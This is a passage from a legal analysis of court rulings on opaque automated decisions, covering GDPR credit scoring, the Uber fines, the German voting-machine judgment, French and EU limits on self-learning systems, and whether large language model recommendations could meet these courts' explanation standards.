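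This follows the wording of the GDPR, but it can leave people unable to find out how a score affected them. A shop may offer a customer payment in advance but no instalments, without telling him that a score was the reason. He can ask the agency who received his data, but the agency may not know what the recipient did with it. The Bayreuth presumption is fairer because the company that used the score can easily explain how it did so. The CJEU may have to rule on credit scoring again, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request for a preliminary ruling.

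### Fines, and the Uber case

Some regulators have issued fines as well as orders to explain. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to customers who asked why software had refused them a credit card, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

The Dutch authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that suspected fraud led to a temporary block, while persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn through the platform while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that no human had been involved and that Uber had not given drivers enough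 information.

Uber's fine was €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. Uber ran the software and blocked the accounts itself, so it could not claim that another company had made the decisions. It has announced an appeal, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, and a court may still reduce or annul the fine. Even so, a fine of this size gives large companies a much stronger reason to comply than the orders in CK's case gave Dun & Bradstreet.

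### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring and for deciding eligibility for public benefits. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

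Mrs Dunn could use Article 86 even if a caseworker had read her file and genuinely considered the score, provided the software met the Act's definition of an AI system, which a simple formula might not. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may know little about how it works, so the gap that *SCHUFA* closed could reopen. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to supply information that helps users interpret the output.

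The EU has postponed that requirement, along with other rules for high-risk systems of this kind, from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are also postponed. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 in practice before December 2027.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under that text, the Austrian energy supplier would not have needed to show that checking applications by hand was unrealistic. The package was still a proposal in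 mid-2026, when PPC Land reported that European data protection authorities opposed another part of it, a narrower definition of personal data.

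## Limits on voting computers and self-learning systems in Germany, France and the EU

The rulings on credit scores establish what people can learn about an automated decision. Four other European rulings limit which machines the state may use, or set conditions for using them. The oldest concerns the 2005 election to the German federal parliament, the Bundestag, in which about two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Two complainants objected that nobody in the polling stations could tell whether the machines had recorded and counted the votes correctly.

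### Votes that nobody could recount

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) describes the voting computers in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). A voter pressed keys on a panel that looked like a ballot paper, and a small display guided her through the process. The computer stored her vote only on a removable memory module, added up all the votes at the end of the day and showed or printed the totals. Its program was on two chips under a screwed-on cover, which the manufacturer had sealed.

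Polling officials could compare the number of votes in the machine with the number of people who had voted. Suppose that 600 people vote, 300 for each of two candidates, and a faulty program moves 30 votes from one to the other. The machine reports

330 + 270 = 600

The total matches the list of voters, so the officials notice nothing. A second count would give the same wrong result, because the machine can only read the votes it has stored. With paper ballots, anyone watching the count would see two piles of 300.

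The judges held that elections must be public, a principle they derived from the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. They reasoned that monitoring elections in a republic is the citizens' own task. If the state uses voting computers, citizens must therefore be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Nedap machines failed this test, and so did the federal ordinance on voting machines, because it did not require such a check. The judges upheld the act of parliament behind the ordinance because it left room for machines that keep a second record of the votes.

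This standard of intelligibility doesn't require voters to understand the machine. The judges gave the example of a computer that prints each vote on paper, lets the voter check the print-out before she casts her vote, and keeps the print-out for a recount. They also mentioned ballot scanners and digital pens that record a vote as the voter marks a paper slip. Even if the software in such a device were secret or extremely complex, people could still count the paper. Each voter can check the record because she knows how she voted. Mrs Dunn's risk score of 71 can't be checked this way, because nobody in the housing office knows her true risk.

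### Why official tests and seals were not enough

A federal technical institute tested a sample of each type of machine, and the interior ministry approved the type and authorised its use in the election. The manufacturer declared that every machine was identical to the sample, and either the manufacturer or the local authority checked before the election that each one worked. The Bundestag, which considered the complaints first, relied on the ministry's view that these measures ruled out manipulation as effectively as the safeguards for paper ballots.

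The judges objected that citizens had to trust the result of an inspection they could not repeat, and did not rule on complaints about the quality of the tests. The institute examined its samples long before the election, and only specialists could judge its work. The ministry had also refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Publishing them would not have changed the ruling, because the judges thought that even publishing the source code would contribute little to the check they required.

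The Spanish Supreme Court valued source code much more highly in the BOSCO case, but it faced a different problem. Civio, the foundation that requested BOSCO's code, wanted to compare the program with a regulation and had the expertise to do it. A voter wants to know whether a particular machine recorded her vote correctly on election day, and published code would not show her that the machine was running it.

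The Bundesverfassungsgericht also thought voting computers needed special precautions because one programming error can affect every machine of that type, which the Spanish judges later called the "multiplier effect".

The principle has exceptions. Postal voting weakens public monitoring, for example, but the state can justify it because it lets more people take part. The judges found no equally good reason for the Nedap machines:

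- Computers can prevent counting errors and accidentally spoiled ballots, but a computer with a paper record can do the same.
- A secret ballot does not require a secret count, and a voter can check the record of her own vote without showing it to anyone.
- The constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and officials usually had a preliminary result from paper ballots within hours anyway.

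### Why the election result stood

The complainants won on the law, but the judges refused to order new elections in the affected constituencies. There was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated, so they considered any effect on the parliament's composition "marginal at most" and gave more weight to preserving a parliament elected in good faith. They also noted that the authorities had not deliberately violated the constitution and that the law had been unclear at the time.

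The court ruled the machines unconstitutional because errors in them would be hard to detect, yet it let the result stand partly because nobody had detected any. These reasons are in some tension, but the alternative was to remove elected members of parliament because of an error that might never have happened. A court would face a similar difficulty if it found that an agency had used an uncheckable program for thousands of benefit decisions. It could forbid further use of the program without knowing which earlier decisions were wrong.

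The ruling kept voting machines out of later elections. The 2005 Bundestag election was the last in which they were an option, according to *Voting machines*, a page by Germany's federal returning officer. Germany could comply fairly easily because most of the country had never stopped using paper ballots. Idaho, by contrast, had to build a new budget tool before it could replace the one a federal court had rejected.

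### Whether cryptography could replace paper

The judges left open whether other technology could meet their standard. The main candidate is a cryptographic voting system, which publishes all votes in encrypted form so that anyone can check the total without learning how a particular person voted.

A toy version hides each vote by adding a secret random number to it. Three people vote on a proposal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

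| Voter | Vote | Secret number | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Ben | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Cem | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The published numbers add up to 69. The system also publishes the sum of the secret numbers, which is 67, so anyone can work out that there were

69 − 67 = 2

yes votes. Ada can find her 18 on the public list. But a dishonest machine could have recorded a no vote for her and added 18 instead of 17. The list would still show 18, the sum of the secret numbers would be 68, and the proposal would have only one yes vote. Ada could not tell the difference. Real systems guard against this with mathematical proofs, and some let voters test the machine by making it reveal how it encrypted a trial ballot. Checking the proofs takes software, and knowing why they are convincing takes some training in cryptography.

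Such a system partly answers the judges' criticism of official testing. The proofs cover the votes people actually cast, and any party or newspaper could check them with its own software instead of relying on a government institute. But ordinary voters would still have to trust an expert, even if they could choose which one. The judges required that citizens be able to check the election themselves without technical knowledge, so cryptography alone would probably fail. A system that also produced paper ballots for counting by hand should pass, but only because of the paper ballots.

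### French limits on decisions by algorithm alone

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection bill that let public authorities make more decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. Before it took effect, a group of senators challenged its constitutionality in the Constitutional Council. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so an authority might not know which rules it had applied to someone. They also argued that the authority could not publish those rules in advance, as it must with ordinary regulations.

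The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this part of the bill because of the safeguards around it:

- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, tell the person its main features.
- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm when it decides the appeal.
- If the case goes to court, the judge can require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics.
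- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The Council drew two prohibitions from the legislation. An authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The second prohibition follows from the authority's duty to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to her, which it cannot do if it no longer knows the algorithm's rules.

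Under the first prohibition, a benefits agency can still rely on the French secrecy exception that De Bellis describes for fraud-detection programs. But if the agency cannot reveal even the basic principles of its program, it may not let the program stop anyone's payments by itself.

Both prohibitions apply only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision. If an official in Lyon considered Mrs Dunn's file together with a score from a secret or self-revising program, the Council's limits would not apply. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores may have narrowed this gap, since a score can now count as an automated decision if its recipient relies heavily on it.

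### Air passengers and criteria set in advance

EU law on air passengers has no such gap, because its limit on self-learning systems applies even though an officer checks every result. The Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data to a police unit in each member state. The data can include seats, luggage weight, payment details and requests for special meals (Kuşkonmaz, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, 2023). The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" that are supposed to indicate terrorism or serious crime. *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by the legal scholar Janneke Gerards, quotes the European Commission's example of passengers who paid cash for last-minute tickets on a route that drug traffickers often use.

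A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's constitutional court referred ten questions to the CJEU. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that because the criteria must be "pre-determined", police may not use "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

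The judges added a second reason, which was opacity. Officers must individually review each match before the unit passes it on, and the judges considered this essential because the software produces a fairly substantial number of false matches. Invented figures show why this is likely. Suppose that 50 of a million passengers are smuggling drugs. The software flags 40 of them, along with one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000 innocent people. The share of flagged passengers who are smugglers is

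40 / 1,040 = 3.8 percent

The CJEU warned that it might be impossible to understand why a self-learning program had produced a match, which could make an officer's review of the match pointless. An officer who knows that the software flagged a man for paying cash the night before his flight can look for an innocent explanation, such as a funeral, but she has little to check if she sees only that there was a match. This opacity could also deprive passengers of an effective remedy, particularly if they wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

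When the police use permitted criteria, passengers must be able to understand during the administrative procedure how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities do not have to reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria, the evidence and how the programs operate. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is threatened. Kuşkonmaz argues, based on earlier cases the judges cited, that passengers are also entitled to know how the system reached the particular decision about them.

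The judges required the criteria to include facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt, and the police to review the criteria regularly. They also prohibited criteria that look neutral but disadvantage particular groups, such as people of a certain religion or ethnic origin. In their view, officers could instead rely on experience of how suspects behave when they book and travel.

Gerards doubts that this will prevent discrimination, since officers' experience can also reflect stereotypes and human profiling may produce just as many errors. She has more confidence in the procedural safeguards, such as documentation and access for courts and regulators. Her criticism is fair, but a judge can examine a written rule more easily than a pattern hidden in a model. If officers flag late bookings on a certain route, for example, a judge can ask for their evidence and test whether the rule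 mainly affects one ethnic group.

### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more flexible approach to police software on 16 February 2023, in the joined cases 1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20. State laws in Hesse and Hamburg let police connect separate databases and search them automatically for links between people, places and events. Hesse's police did this with hessenDATA, a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg's police had not yet used this power.

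The judges held that how intrusive such an analysis is depends on the data and the method. Looking up a known suspect's car in one register reveals little new. Software that combines many registers can produce new suspicions, including about people who are in police files only because they witnessed or reported a crime. The more intrusive the analysis, the stronger the grounds the police need. For a seriously intrusive analysis, there must be at least an identifiable danger to a particularly important interest, such as a person's life. A legislature that wants to let the police act on weaker grounds must limit the data and methods by law.

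Hesse and Hamburg had set hardly any such limits, so the judges found both provisions unconstitutional. The judges did not ban self-learning systems from police work, but they required special procedural safeguards. They considered such systems potentially very intrusive, because the systems can develop their own patterns and become hard for officials to trace. They also treated a statutory ban on self-learning systems as one way to make a police power less intrusive. Under this approach, a self-learning program that sorts reports of stolen bicycles would need weaker safeguards than one that identifies possible terrorists.

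The Hamburg provision became void at once. The Hesse provision stayed in force with restrictions until the end of September 2023 at the latest, and the state parliament passed a revised version that summer. Bavaria gave its police a similar power in 2024. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation that had also supported the case against Hesse and Hamburg, filed a constitutional complaint against the Bavarian power in July 2025. A drawback of a graduated standard, as the new complaint shows, is that each legislature can draw the lines differently and each new law may need its own ruling.

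### What counts as self-learning

It is unclear whether the French and EU limits cover only systems that keep changing while officials use them, or also models that engineers train once and then leave unchanged.

Suppose a police program gives passengers 3 points for paying cash and 2 for booking late, and flags anyone with at least 6. On Monday, Ms Novak pays cash for a late booking and scores 5. The program then processes new cases and raises the weight for cash to 4. On Friday she makes the same kind of booking, scores 6 and gets stopped, although no official has changed the rule. *Ligue des droits humains* clearly prohibits this program. In a second version, a learning procedure works out the weights of 3 and 2 from past cases and engineers then lock them, so Ms Novak scores 5 on both days.

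On a narrow reading of the EU and French rulings, the second program is lawful. The EU ruling refers to systems that can modify the assessment "without human intervention or review", and the French decision refers to algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval. A fixed model can't do either. Even a model that regularly learns from new data might be acceptable if an official approves each new version before the police use it. Gerards compares approving a trained model to taking a snapshot, which quickly becomes outdated because the data keep changing, but she adds that people can easily lose control of systems that keep updating themselves. She finds the EU wording ambiguous, but thinks it may allow machine learning to set criteria under very strict conditions.

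The wording of the EU ruling also supports a broader reading. The judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same, but machine learning also produces fixed models. Their argument about opacity applies to fixed models too, since a model with millions of parameters is no easier to understand once training stops. The French decision similarly says that the legislation lets authorities apply only rules and criteria they have defined in advance. An authority arguably hasn't "defined" criteria that a learning procedure found in old files.

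Thönnes (2021) noted before the ruling that researchers and policy papers generally expected self-learning algorithms to produce the directive's pre-determined criteria. On that view, "pre-determined" meant only that the criteria existed before the software assessed a passenger. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the ruling as an attempt to limit the use of such algorithms in developing the criteria, which would restrict training as well as later updates.

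Commentators also disagree on how strict the ban is. Kuşkonmaz calls it a de facto ban on machine learning to the extent that the technology prevents people from obtaining an effective remedy. Thönnes, as Kuşkonmaz reports, thinks the ban applies only if a system both adapts without human intervention and is too opaque for people to challenge its results. He fears that authorities will look for "the right AI" to avoid meeting one of these conditions. Kuşkonmaz thinks this would be difficult, because even if officials choose a model's features in advance, such as payment method and booking date, the model may learn its own rules for combining them. A court would need technical details of those rules before it could call them pre-determined.

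The narrow reading fits the wording better because both courts linked their prohibition to a lack of human control, and the EU judges wrote only that opacity "might" make a match impossible to understand. None of the four rulings dealt with a model that engineers had trained and then left unchanged, so the broader reading remains possible.

A fixed model must still meet the other requirements, so the choice between the readings matters less. In France, an authority that bases decisions solely on such a model must explain in detail how the model processed each person's case. Under the PNR Directive, a court must be able to examine the program's criteria and how it works. The program with fixed weights of 3 and 2 would easily meet both requirements. A fixed model with millions of parameters, which could include a large language model, might fall outside the ban on self-learning systems but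 still be unlawful because nobody can explain its results.

The narrow reading also depends on what officials do when they approve a new version. Suppose a police official approves an updated passenger model because it found 42 smugglers in a test where the old one found 40. She has reviewed its performance, but she may not know that it now treats cash payments as more suspicious. Her approval might count as human review under the EU ruling, which does not define the term. It would not be enough for a fully automated decision in France, where the authority must also be able to explain to Ms Novak what changed between Monday and Friday.

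## Which standards courts could enforce

Courts have set eleven standards for what people must be able to understand about a decision or the software behind it, counting the German test for voting computers and the limits on self-learning systems. Some authorities changed their practice within months of losing, while others are still in litigation years later.

For comparison, a standard counts as enforceable if it passes three tests:

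- a court can tell whether the authority or company has met its duty;
- the court has a sanction if it has not;
- the operator of the system changed its conduct.

Judging a standard by operators' conduct depends partly on luck, because a sound standard can look weak if one ministry refuses to comply. In the table, "unclear" means that public evidence does not establish whether the operator complied.

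| Standard | Who must understand | What the operator must produce | Remedy | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification or replication (Houston) | The person affected or her expert | Enough data, formulas and code to redo the score | No dismissal over a score she can't test, by settlement | Yes, but Houston had already dropped the scores |
| Warnings (Wisconsin) | The sentencing judge | A written notice of the tool's limits | None for Loomis, whose sentence stood | Unclear |
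| Proof of validation (Canada) | The prison service | Research on whether the tools work for Indigenous prisoners | Declaration without a deadline | Unclear |
| A working copy (England, drug costs) | Companies and other consultees | A model they can run with their own numbers | Release of the model and 42 days to comment | Yes |
| The authority's own knowledge (England, police) | The police force | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Declaration | Policies changed, testing unclear |
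| Legality (Australia, South Africa) | The court | Enough of the calculation to compare with the law | Invalid debts in Australia, invalid checks in South Africa | Australia yes, South Africa awaiting an appeal ruling |
| Disclosed assumptions (Netherlands) | Objectors, their experts and the court | Choices, data and assumptions, without a request | Court can set aside the decision or the legislation | SyRI ended, otherwise unclear |
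| Source code (Italy, Spain) | Outside experts | The code, and in Italy a plain-language account too | Unlawful assignments in Italy, order to release in Spain | Spain no, Italy unclear |
| Individual explanation (EU) | The person affected | An intelligible account of how the operator used her data | Orders, penalties and fines | Not for over five years in CK's case |
| Verifiability by ordinary citizens (Germany) | Any voter | A record that people can check and recount | Machines unlawful, election result stood | Yes |
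| Bar on self-learning (France, EU) | The authority, reviewing officers and courts | Criteria that people set or approve in advance | Authority may not use the system | Unclear |

### The standards that pass

The German election standard, the duty to supply a working copy and the legality test are the most clearly enforceable. A judge can see without an expert whether a polling station has paper votes that people can recount, or whether a spreadsheet recalculates when someone types in a new number. Legality takes more work to test because someone must establish what the software calculated, but courts routinely compare decisions with statutes. The sanction was also simple in all three situations, since the authority could no longer rely on the voting machine, the consultation or the debt.

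Courts could also enforce a requirement that scores be verifiable, though the case for this standard is weaker. An expert can rerun a score to check whether the number matches, and a school district that refuses access can no longer use the score. But Houston had let its contract lapse before it promised anything, so it is hard to say how much the ruling changed its conduct. According to AFT, the settlement also created a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on teacher appraisals. The settlement binds only Houston, although Education Week (2017) counted the case among more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed across the country at about the same time.

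The Dutch rule on disclosed assumptions has become stronger because judges now count an authority's failure to disclose against it. After the SyRI judgment, the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social security disputes, ruled on GALOP II, a project in which a risk model selected addresses for welfare checks. A man whose home investigators had visited suspected that the model had picked him on discriminatory grounds. Nobody could tell how the model selected addresses, so the judges could not rule out discrimination and held that the visits were unlawful. Mr Bakker, the invented welfare recipient whom a secret model selected, could therefore challenge the selection as well as the decision that followed.

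Missing reasons can have a similar effect. Zußner and Wang's *Case 2* (2026) collects national answers to a hypothetical case in which an authority refuses a kiosk licence because an AI program gave a negative opinion. The contributors on Austria, China and the EU all thought the authority could not repair the decision by supplying the missing reasons in court. According to the Austrian answer, adequate reasons do not require the source code. In France, a decision based on algorithmic processing has been void since July 2020 if it lacks the required statement that the authority used an algorithm, according to the French answer in Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026). Annulment is a reliable sanction because it doesn't depend on the authority's cooperation. But it removes only one decision at a time, and Australia's Robodebt scheme continued through years of such defeats.

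### The standards that fall short

A breach of the duty to release source code is easy to see, but Spain's ministry can keep using BOSCO in the meantime.

Individual explanations are hard to enforce, first because a court cannot easily tell whether the operator has complied. A judge can see that a readable letter has arrived, but to check whether it describes the real calculation, she needs the material that the operator wants to withhold, so a false but plausible explanation may be accepted. The judges in Vienna had to appoint an expert to make this check.

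When an authority has a duty to validate a tool or to know whether it is biased, a court can easily establish that the authority never looked into the matter, as in Canada and South Wales. It is much harder to decide whether an authority has done enough, and both courts issued only declarations. A court could probably enforce either duty by setting a deadline and barring further use of the tool after it.

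Warnings are the weakest of the eleven standards, because nobody can check whether a warning changed how a judge thought. The ban on self-learning systems has a strong sanction, but a court could detect a breach only if the authority keeps records of each version of its software.

### Stop orders and disclosure orders

These results suggest that operators may obey orders to stop using a system more readily than orders to disclose or explain it. The SyRI ruling ended the system's use, and voters throughout Germany went back to paper ballots. But Spain has not released BOSCO's code, and the credit agency in CK's case disclosed nothing more after the 2019 order.

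Uber resisted a court order to explain automated dismissals despite financial penalties. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had to give drivers information about automated decisions to dismiss them. That October, a court found that Uber had not complied and imposed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the judge thought Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model.

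There are exceptions for both disclosure orders and stop orders. England's drug-cost agency, NICE, obeyed a disclosure order and then changed its general practice. Arkansas spent months trying to get around an order to stop using an algorithm.

Arkansas home-care recipients said the state's algorithm had cut their hours of care by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted a rule. The department responded with an emergency rule that would let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. In April 2019 the state supreme court voted five to two to overturn the contempt finding. It reasoned that Griffen had asked for a properly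 adopted rule and that an emergency rule was one, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The two dissenters thought the department had circumvented the order.

By then the dispute was over in practice. The Arkansas department had held public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and in October 2018 Griffen let it use the algorithm again. The department did so only until January 2019, when it switched to a different method.

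The ban also delayed decisions for the people it was meant to protect. When it ended, almost 2,400 applications for care were waiting, and more than 2,800 people were overdue for an annual assessment. The recipients' lawyer argued that nurses could have made these decisions in the meantime, as they had before 2016. A stop order is much safer for claimants if the court also says what the agency must do instead.

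Whether an order was obeyed therefore depended less on its type than on how hard it was to obey compared with the consequences of refusing. SyRI and the German voting machines were easy to give up because neither was in wide use. NICE only had to send out a spreadsheet it already had, and refusing would have left its advice open to challenge. Obeying was harder for Idaho, which first had to find a new budget tool.

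Suppose that a program saves an agency €2 million a year, and a court fines the agency €4,000 for each day it withholds an explanation. A year of refusal costs

4,000 × 365 = €1.46 million

so the agency is still €540,000 better off if it keeps the program and its secret. If the court instead forbids the agency to use the program until it explains it, refusal costs the full €2 million a year. The secret would have to be worth more than that. Evidence from outside these rulings points the same way. Spain's police stopped using their AI program VeriPol in October 2024 because it lacked legal validity, Civio reports.

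A large enough fine could have the same effect. The Dutch regulator's €825 million fine against Uber is the second-largest so far under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. At €4,000 a day, Uber would take about 565 years to owe that much. But Uber is appealing, and few regulators are likely to impose a similar fine on a ministry.

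This evidence comes from about a dozen disputes that differ in many other ways, but it is enough to reject a simple rule that stop orders work and disclosure orders don't.

### What a survey of 168 cases can show

In *Beyond Explanation* (March 2026), independent researcher Matthew Stewart surveyed disputes from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm had contributed to a harmful decision. He searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, journalism and advocacy groups' case lists. Of the 168 cases he kept, 120 had ended. Challengers won 101 of the 109 ended cases in which they had some access to evidence (93 percent) and 1 of the 11 in which they had none (9 percent).

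Stewart also recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision. Challengers with access to evidence won 94 percent of cases, whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had received a detailed explanation but had no access to evidence lost. He concludes that people need the means to test a decision more than they need an explanation of it.

He rightly presents these figures as a diagnosis, not as proof that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many disputes without evidence never reach a court. Judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that already look strong. Challengers who gain access and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it counts as a loss.

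The coding creates further problems. Stewart classified every case himself. When he reclassified 50 of them two weeks later, he gave 47 the same code for access, which shows he was consistent but not that others would agree. He counted a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win, although defendants sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

One rule for borderline cases is more damaging. Stewart coded challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they said only that it was biased. Specific claims are more likely to succeed regardless of the evidence behind them, so the coding rule itself produces part of the result.

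Some of the codes also look wrong. The survey lists SyRI as a win with full access, but neither the claimants nor the judges ever saw the risk model. It lists CK's case the same way, although she won her ruling because the agency had withheld the information. Moving just these two cases changes the record without access from 1 in 11 to

3 / 13 = 23 percent

The New Jersey dispute over DNA software is also counted as a win with full access, but the defendant won the access itself, so access can't be the reason he won. The totals are inconsistent too. One table shows 1 win in 11 cases without access, another shows 1 in 13, and the list of cases yields 1 in 14. The list also includes three defeats as cases without access that the text describes as cases with it.

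A gap this wide would probably remain with better coding, but its size means little. The survey also stops at the ruling or settlement, so a challenger counts as a winner even if the operator never complies. Stewart lists a victory that produces no correction among the ways a challenge can fail, but leaves that problem to later research.

### How legal scholars' predictions have fared

Most of the main scholarly positions on opaque decisions predate these rulings or appeared alongside them. In her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*, the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that programmers were changing policy when they translated it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained more than 900 incorrect rules. She wanted agencies to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision, test their software, publish its source code and require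 hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on it. Robodebt and BOSCO support her argument. Of her proposals, publishing source code has met the most resistance. An audit trail looks more enforceable because a court can easily check whether one exists, but none of the eleven standards specifically requires one.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr took a more relaxed view in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019). They argued that US law mainly requires the government to give adequate reasons, which it can do by explaining what an algorithm is designed to achieve and showing that it works. The government would rarely have to disclose the code or explain exactly how the algorithm produced each result. *Loomis* supports their view, as does the Supreme Court's focus on typical error rates in *Mathews*. The Houston and Idaho rulings weigh against their view, because the judges asked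 whether a particular person could find a mistake in her own result. Both rulings came mainly from trial judges, so Coglianese and Lehr may still be right about what higher courts would require. But their standard still depends on someone having tested the tool, which neither Idaho nor Wisconsin had properly done.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq argued against a right to have a human decide, because human decisions can be just as biased and hard to examine. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The record of human checks gives him some support. Officers in London stopped the wrong man after a facial recognition match, and Loomis's judge cited a score that came with a warning. But human review helped in Australia, where tribunal members could consider payslips that the software had not used. The value of human review seems to depend on whether the reviewer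 has new evidence and the power to change the result. Huq's alternative requires a court to order tests and enforce the order, which the Canadian court did not do.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguished two complaints in their 2018 article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. People may be unable to find out what rule a model follows, or they may know the rule but not see why anyone should accept it. Explaining the model addresses only the first complaint. To address the second, they proposed that developers document their choices and the reasons for them. Stewart cites them and offers his survey results on explanations as support, but those results have the same weaknesses as the rest of his survey. The Dutch nitrogen case is better evidence, because the judges knew which growth rate ministers had assumed but could not tell whether it was cautious.

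## Can large language models meet the courts' standards?

None of the eleven standards comes from a case about a large language model, which is an AI model that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write recommendations and reasons. Suppose Mrs Dunn's housing office replaces its scoring formula with such a model. The office submits her whole file, including letters, bank records and address history, with a prompt (an instruction in plain language) to recommend keeping or cutting her benefit and to give reasons. A caseworker reads the result and decides.

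### How a language model reaches a recommendation

The software splits the prompt and the file into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into numbers. It combines these with the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the recommendation is complete. Many models first produce intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, in the same way. The software never applies a written rule such as "add 15 points for each change of address".

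Suppose the text so far is "The office should" and the next word is "cut" with a probability of 55 percent and "keep" with 45 percent. A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses. At a temperature of 1 it draws at random, so about 45 of 100 identical requests would end in "keep". At 0 it always takes the more likely word, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't, because computers round their results as they add. The last digits therefore depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the server and its workload. When two words are almost equally likely, these small differences can reverse the recommendation.

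In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models answer the same legal question consistently. They took 500 questions from US appeals in which the judges had split two to one, and put each question to three models 20 times at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The questions were deliberately hard and the models are now old, but *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports that repeated requests to extract the issues from court judgments still produced different outputs at zero temperature with a fixed random seed.

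The instability is probably worst in close cases, which are also the ones claimants have most reason to contest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how Jev, a related kind of model that returns probabilities instead of text, judged whether answers met grading criteria. Over five passes on one set of answers, about 3 percent of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

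### What the code and weights would reveal

Spain's Supreme Court ordered the release of BOSCO's source code so that outsiders could compare the program with the regulation. Releasing the code that runs a language model would not allow this comparison, because the same code runs whether the model assesses a benefit or writes a poem, and the weights and the prompt determine what it does.

If the vendor published the weights, Mrs Dunn's expert would receive billions of numbers, but no single number would show her how the model treats a change of address. That treatment is spread over many weights that also process other information. The weights would still help her, because she could run the model on her own computer as often as she liked. In that respect, they are more like the working spreadsheet that England's drug-cost agency had to release than BOSCO's code.

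A court could treat the prompt like source code. If it includes an instruction to treat frequent moves as a sign of undeclared income, anyone can see that the housing statute contains no such rule. But a lawful prompt does not prove that the decision is lawful, because the model may count Mrs Dunn's moves against her without being instructed to. The Italian and Dutch disclosure standards would therefore work only in part. The office could translate its prompt into the legal rule behind it, as Italian judges require, and publish its choices and data, as Dutch judges require. But it could not disclose the assumptions the model acquired in training, because it would not know them.

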